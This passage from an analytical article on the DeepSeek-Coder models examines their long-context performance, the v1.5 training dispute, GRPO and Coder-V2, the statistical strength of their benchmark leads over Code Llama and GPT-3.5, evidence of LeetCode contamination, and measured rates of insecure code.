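The best evidence on how the models handle long inputs is in the Coder-V2 paper. Zhu and colleagues used RepoBench, a test of next-line prediction in real projects, with only code from December 2023. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder predicted 39.7% of Python lines exactly with inputs of about 2K tokens and 38.5% with 16K. In Java it fell from 47.9% to 43.6%. By comparison, StarCoder2, at 15 billion parameters, dropped from 35.7% to 25.1% in Python, so DeepSeek's extension did keep the model from breaking down on longer inputs. But the model got no visible benefit from the extra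 text, whereas Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter model from Mistral, rose from 42.1% to 51.5% in Python over the same range. The problems differ from one length to the next, so these changes are only a rough guide.

People who ran the weights in other software could also lose the extension by accident. The README warns users of one such program that the output will be wrong unless they set the RoPE scaling to 4 by hand.

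### Version 1.5 and the dispute over it

In January 2024 DeepSeek added DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5, which it made by training its general 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-LLM, on 2 trillion further tokens. (The technical report's conclusion gives the figure as 2 billion, evidently a slip.) Source code made up 70% of the new data, and the rest was text about code, text about mathematics, and general English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained v1.5 only to predict the next token, without the earlier models' gap-filling task, and used a shorter window of 4K tokens.

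The base models compare as follows. GSM8K tests school mathematics and MATH tests competition mathematics, and the models solved the problems in both by writing programs. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, BBH consists of reasoning puzzles, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

| Test | Original 6.7B | v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, eight languages | 44.7 | 43.2 |
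| MBPP | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| MATH | 19.2 | 24.7 |
| MMLU | 36.6 | 49.1 |
| BBH | 44.3 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag | 53.8 | 69.9 |

The instruct versions show the same pattern, losing 2 points on HumanEval and gaining 5 to 17 points in mathematics and language. Guo and colleagues conclude that the most effective code models are "those built upon robust general LLMs", because a model has to understand instructions in ordinary language before it can carry them out.

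In *DeepSeek Core Readings 0*, the blogger 152334H calls DeepSeek's conclusion "motivated reasoning", objecting that v1.5 is worse at coding, its intended purpose, despite 2 trillion more tokens of training than either the original DeepSeek-Coder or the general model.

This criticism of the experiment is right. The original model had trained on about 260 billion tokens of natural language, a small fraction of what the general model had, so v1.5 was bound to do better on language tests. The data for v1.5 also included mathematical text, which was not a category in the original mix. To show that starting from a general model helps, DeepSeek would have needed a second model trained from scratch on the same 4 trillion tokens in a different order, and it reports no such model. Still, v1.5 could be the better choice for a user who didn't need infilling or long inputs, because it gave up only a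 point or two in coding for large gains in everything else.

### What DeepSeek built from it

Version 1.5 mattered most as a starting point for other work. Shao, Wang and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath*, February 2024) trained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. They report that starting from a code model worked better for mathematics than starting from a general one, and that code training helped even when the model solved problems without writing programs.

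The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes its more successful answers more likely. The standard method, PPO, trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the score the first is likely to get, so that training can reward answers that beat the estimate. GRPO removes the critic, which saves a great deal of memory and computing. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. With GRPO, Shao and colleagues raised their instruct model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9%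 to 88.2% on GSM8K.

DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and the method spread well beyond the company. In 2026, researchers were still working out how it behaves. *Predictable GRPO*, published that year, offers a mathematical model of its training dynamics.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released in June 2024, used the v1.5 approach on a much larger scale. DeepSeek started with a partly trained copy of its general model V2, already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more, of which 60% was source code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language. The larger model has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion of them for each token. The context window grew to 128K tokens and the number of programming languages to 338.

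DeepSeek also used GRPO to train Coder-V2 on programming problems with test cases. It trained a separate model on the test results to predict the reward, instead of rewarding Coder-V2 directly for passing the tests, because some problems had too few tests to catch a wrong program. This worked better on the company's internal problems. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real reported bugs in whole repositories, the large Coder-V2 solved 12.7% and the old 33-billion-parameter model solved none.

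Coder-V2's success doesn't settle the argument over v1.5 either, because Coder-V2 was much larger and had much more training. It did show that a model could specialise in code with little loss of its other abilities. It scored higher than the chat version of V2 on BBH (83.9 against 79.7) and slightly higher on MMLU. It scored lower mainly on factual recall, with 82.3 against 86.7 on the trivia test TriviaQA.

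Because the two lines now differed so little, DeepSeek combined them. V2.5, released in September 2024, merged the V2 chat model with Coder-V2. V3, released that December and later the basis for R1, was a general model from the start. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of code and mathematics than V2 had, and kept the prefix-suffix-middle format from DeepSeek-Coder.

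## The claims against GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, and what others found

Guo and colleagues claim that their 33-billion-parameter base model beats every other open-weight code model, including Code Llama 34B, and that the instruct version beats GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tests. Independent tests largely confirm the lead over Code Llama. The lead over GPT-3.5 is small and may be partly due to contamination, which means that the training data included test problems or their solutions.

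The claims rest mainly on four sets of programming problems:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each asking for a short function. DeepSeek also used translations into seven other languages.
- MBPP is a collection of simple Python exercises, of which DeepSeek used 500.
- DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science tasks that call for libraries such as NumPy and Pandas.
- DeepSeek's own LeetCode set has 180 problems from contests that the site LeetCode held between July 2023 and January 2024, with 100 test cases for each.

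DeepSeek also averaged scores over seven sets of mathematics problems, which the models solved by writing short programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A dash means DeepSeek published no score.

| Test | Code Llama 34B | 6.7B base | 33B base | 33B instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 48.2 | 49.4 | 56.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 84.1 |
| HumanEval, eight languages | 41.0 | 44.7 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 76.5 |
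| MBPP | 55.2 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| DS-1000 | 34.3 | 30.5 | 40.2 | – | – | – |
| Mathematics | 62.0 | 54.7 | 65.8 | – | – | – |
| LeetCode, all | – | – | – | 27.8 | 23.3 | 40.6 |
| LeetCode, hard | – | – | – | 9.1 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

The Code Llama scores are for its base model, and the GPT-4 scores on LeetCode are for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 led throughout.

### The lead over Code Llama

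The 33-billion-parameter base model solved 54 more MBPP problems and 59 more DS-1000 tasks than Code Llama 34B. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves a result. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, these leads are about 3.5 and 2.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The lead of 13 problems on HumanEval in Python is only about 1.4 standard errors, but DeepSeek's model was also ahead in the other seven languages and on all seven sets of mathematics problems. On LeetCode, the instruct version of Code Llama 34B scored 9.4%, about a third of the DeepSeek model's score.

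The results only partly support the claim that the 6.7-billion-parameter model performs about as well as a Code Llama model five times its size. The smaller model scored higher on HumanEval and MBPP, though its lead on the Python version of HumanEval was only two problems. It scored lower on DS-1000 and much lower in mathematics.

BigCode retested the base models for *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, using both the original problems and the stricter versions from EvalPlus, a project that expands existing benchmarks to 80 times as many test cases for HumanEval and 35 times as many for MBPP. Some wrong programs pass the original tests. For example, one HumanEval problem is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. A program that sorts the elements and then converts them to a set can lose the order, but it may still pass because the original test lists are short.

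| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 48.2 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 47.6 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 54.3 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 59.1 |

The 33-billion-parameter model kept its lead on every benchmark, but the lead shrank to about three problems on the stricter version of HumanEval. The 6.7-billion-parameter model fell behind Code Llama 34B on both versions of HumanEval but stayed ahead on MBPP.

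DeepSeek's instruct models did even better at repairing code. BigCode tested models on buggy programs in six languages, and DeepSeek's 6.7- and 33-billion-parameter models each fixed 42.1% on average, against 28.4% for Code Llama 34B. The DeepSeek and Code Llama base models scored closer together on reasoning about what short Python functions do. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model was better at predicting a function's output (48.6% to 42.4%), while Code Llama was ahead by less than a point, well within the noise, at finding an input that would produce a given output.

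DeepSeek's lead over all open-weight models did not last long. BigCode's StarCoder2, with 15 billion parameters, came out in February 2024 and scored 65.1% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, against 58.7% for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model. It also did better in D, Julia, Lua and Perl, four less common programming languages. DeepSeek's corpus had less than a gigabyte each of Julia, Lua and Perl and does not list D, so the apparent cap on smaller languages probably made the model weaker in them.

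### The lead over GPT-3.5

DeepSeek ran GPT-3.5 on only three of its tests: HumanEval, MBPP and LeetCode. The claim that the 33-billion-parameter instruct model beat GPT-3.5 on "most tests" therefore refers to two of the three, HumanEval and LeetCode. On MBPP, it solved four fewer problems than GPT-3.5.

On Python HumanEval the lead is 5 problems out of 164, or 3 percentage points, and on LeetCode it is 8 out of 180, or 4.4 points. If the scores are treated as independent, each lead has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Both leads are within about one standard error, so a different selection of similar problems could easily have reversed either one.

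That calculation is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because both models attempted the same problems. A better one counts only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. Guo and colleagues give only totals, but those are enough to work out the best case for DeepSeek. On HumanEval, its model may have solved everything GPT-3.5 solved plus five more. Two equally good models would split five such problems 5–0, one way or the other, about 6% of the time. On LeetCode, GPT-3.5 solved seven hard problems and DeepSeek's model four, so GPT-3.5 solved at least three problems that DeepSeek's model didn't, and the best case is 11–3 in DeepSeek's favor. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time too. Even in the best case, both results just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

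Scores also differ by a few problems between testers. *ExecRepoBench* (2024), a later benchmark paper, reports that the same 33-billion-parameter instruct model scored 81.1% on HumanEval, solving three more problems than in DeepSeek's own test.

The better evidence for DeepSeek is the multilingual version of HumanEval, where its model beat GPT-3.5 in seven of eight languages, all but TypeScript. It led by almost 12 points in PHP. The languages aren't eight separate tests, because each uses translations of the same 164 problems, but such a consistent lead is harder to dismiss than a lead of five problems in Python.

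Outside tests give mixed results. On MBPP+, GPT-3.5 scored 69.7% and DeepSeek's model 66.7%, according to a copy of EvalPlus's results file on uithub. The gap is about 12 problems, again less than one standard error. The public DS-1000 leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and gives DeepSeek's model 1,073, with GPT-3.5 fixed at 1,000. By the usual Elo formula, DeepSeek's model would win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. However, DS-1000's problems come from Stack Overflow, part of the Stack Exchange network that DeepSeek trained on, and DeepSeek's filter for test problems did not cover this benchmark. DS-1000's creators did alter many of the problems to make memorised answers less useful.

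Guo and colleagues also recommend asking the instruct models to write an outline before the code. With this prompt, the 33-billion-parameter model solved two more LeetCode problems and the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved three more. The smallest model and GPT-3.5 gained nothing overall. These gains are too small to support the claim that the prompt "notably enhances" performance.

The abstract also claims that DeepSeek-Coder outperforms Codex, OpenAI's early family of code models. The comparison used code-cushman-001, a 12-billion-parameter model that had powered the first GitHub Copilot. It scored 33.5% on HumanEval, which was weak by the standards of late 2023.

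### Signs of contamination

DeepSeek built its LeetCode set from recent contests so that the models could not have seen the problems. But Guo and colleagues noticed that their models and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on the July and August 2023 contests than on later ones, and conceded that they could not rule out contamination.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, found much stronger signs that test problems had been in the training data. They collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and recorded the date of each. A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. If its score falls sharply on problems published after about that date, it had probably seen the older ones.

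The 33-billion-parameter instruct model scored much lower on LeetCode problems released after August 2023. The base model's score fell from around 60% on problems from May to around zero on those from September. Monthly scores are noisy because the set has only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but chance is very unlikely to explain a fall of that size. The contests don't seem to have simply become harder either, since GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop. GPT-4o and Mistral's Codestral did show one, but after later dates that matched their own training data. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady.

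Because the base model shows the same pattern, Jain and colleagues suspect that the problems were in the pretraining data. DeepSeek used only repositories created before February 2023, but files could have been added to them later. Many programmers keep all their LeetCode solutions in one repository and add to it for years. A repository from 2021 would pass the filter even if its owner had added a solution in August 2023. This is a likely way for the problems to have entered the training data, though nobody outside DeepSeek can check without access to that data.

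Two of the seven months in DeepSeek's LeetCode set therefore fall in the suspect period. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so only DeepSeek-Coder could have benefited in that comparison.

To avoid the problem, Jain and colleagues compared models only on problems published from September 2023 onwards. They tested four skills: writing a program, repairing one's own failed program, working out the correct output for a test case from the problem description, and predicting what a given program will return. They sampled up to ten answers per problem and averaged the results. The table shows the instruct models and includes both the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 where both have scores.

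| Skill | Code Llama 34B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 12.4 | 21.8 | 20.8 and 22.6 | 33.9 |
| Repairing programs | 12.3 | 23.4 | 23.6 and 23.9 | 35.6 |
| Working out test outputs | 23.0 | 28.3 | 32.5 and 35.4 | 52.9 |
| Predicting what code returns | 28.9 | 26.6 | 33.9 | 44.3 |

On new problems, DeepSeek's model was about as good as GPT-3.5 at writing and repairing programs, but clearly worse at the two tasks that require reasoning about programs. It was much better than Code Llama at writing and repairing programs, but slightly worse at predicting what code returns. The score for writing programs gives equal weight to the easy, medium and hard categories. If every problem counts equally instead, DeepSeek's model scores 23.6, still between the two versions of GPT-3.5, which score 22.6 and 24.6.

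Jain and colleagues also found that open-weight models with extra instruction training tended to do well on HumanEval+ and much worse on their own easy problems, while closed models and base models did about equally well on both. Their main example was DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruct model, which scored about 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy problems. The 33-billion-parameter model was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ but 16.2 points behind on the new problems. The researchers suggest that the instruction data for open-weight models was too narrow and too similar to HumanEval. DeepSeek used about 2 billion tokens of such data and published little about where it came from. The extra test cases in EvalPlus can't detect this kind of overfitting, because a memorised correct program passes them too.

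### Insecure code and harmful use

Guo and colleagues tested code generation, infilling, cross-file completion and mathematics, but not whether the models write insecure code or help with harmful requests such as writing malware. They describe the instruction data as "helpful and impartial" but do not mention training the models to refuse any requests.

For *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, BigCode asked base models to complete C and Python programs in 40 situations where a programmer could easily introduce a well-known kind of security flaw. About a third of the valid completions from DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model had the flaw, compared with about a fifth for Code Llama 7B and two fifths for StarCoder2 7B. BigCode suggests that models that write more working code may also write more code that works but is insecure. The models that did better on HumanEval were not safer, and users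 of any of them had to check the output for security flaws.

BigCode also checked the 6.7-billion-parameter base model for toxic and biased text and found roughly as much as in rival models. These results don't show how the instruct models respond when someone asks for help with an attack.

### How people received and used it

The blogger 152334H wrote in *DeepSeek Core Readings 0* that DeepSeek-Coder beat open-weight code models "solidly" and GPT-3.5 "a bit", and that DeepSeek had put little effort into instruction tuning. Later tests fit this fairly well, although "a bit" now seems to overstate its lead over GPT-3.5. On Hacker News, some users said they used the model every day, while others found it worse than Code Llama. These reports are hard to compare because people had different tasks, used different model sizes and often ran compressed copies. Some disappointed users may also have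 run the model with the wrong RoPE scaling.

For autocompletion, both Continue and Tabby, a completion server that companies can run themselves, came to support the base models.

Other researchers built their own instruct models on the base models. Magicoder, from a group at the University of Illinois, had one version based on DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model and another based on Code Llama 7B. In the repair test by Jain and colleagues, the DeepSeek version scored 19.7% and the Code Llama version 13.2%, which suggests that DeepSeek's was the better base model. The DeepSeek version also slightly outscored DeepSeek's own 6.7-billion-parameter instruct model at writing programs, 18.9% to 17.6%.

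OpenCodeInterpreter, another family of models, built on DeepSeek models of all three sizes but did less well on new problems. Its 33-billion-parameter version scored 19.7% at writing programs, two points below DeepSeek's instruct model. Its 1.3-billion-parameter version scored 3.8%, below the 6.0% of the base model it started from.

### Where it stands now

Newer open-weight models overtook DeepSeek-Coder within a year. In June 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported that the large Coder-V2 scored 90.2% on HumanEval, against 79.3% for the original 33-billion-parameter instruct model. By the end of that year, according to *ExecRepoBench*, an Alibaba Qwen2.5-Coder model with about a fifth of the parameters also beat the 33-billion-parameter model, scoring 84.1% to 75.0% on HumanEval+ and 71.7% to 70.1% on MBPP+.

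Epoch AI's *DeepSeek Coder 33B* page places the model 238th of 248 on the research group's general index of AI capability, level with Google's small Gemma 2B. It ranked 23rd of 30 when it came out. But the index bases this model's score only on school mathematics, science questions, general exam questions and a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. None of these tests coding, so neither rank is much evidence of how well the model writes programs.

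Open-weight models as a group have stayed fairly close to closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different measure and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.
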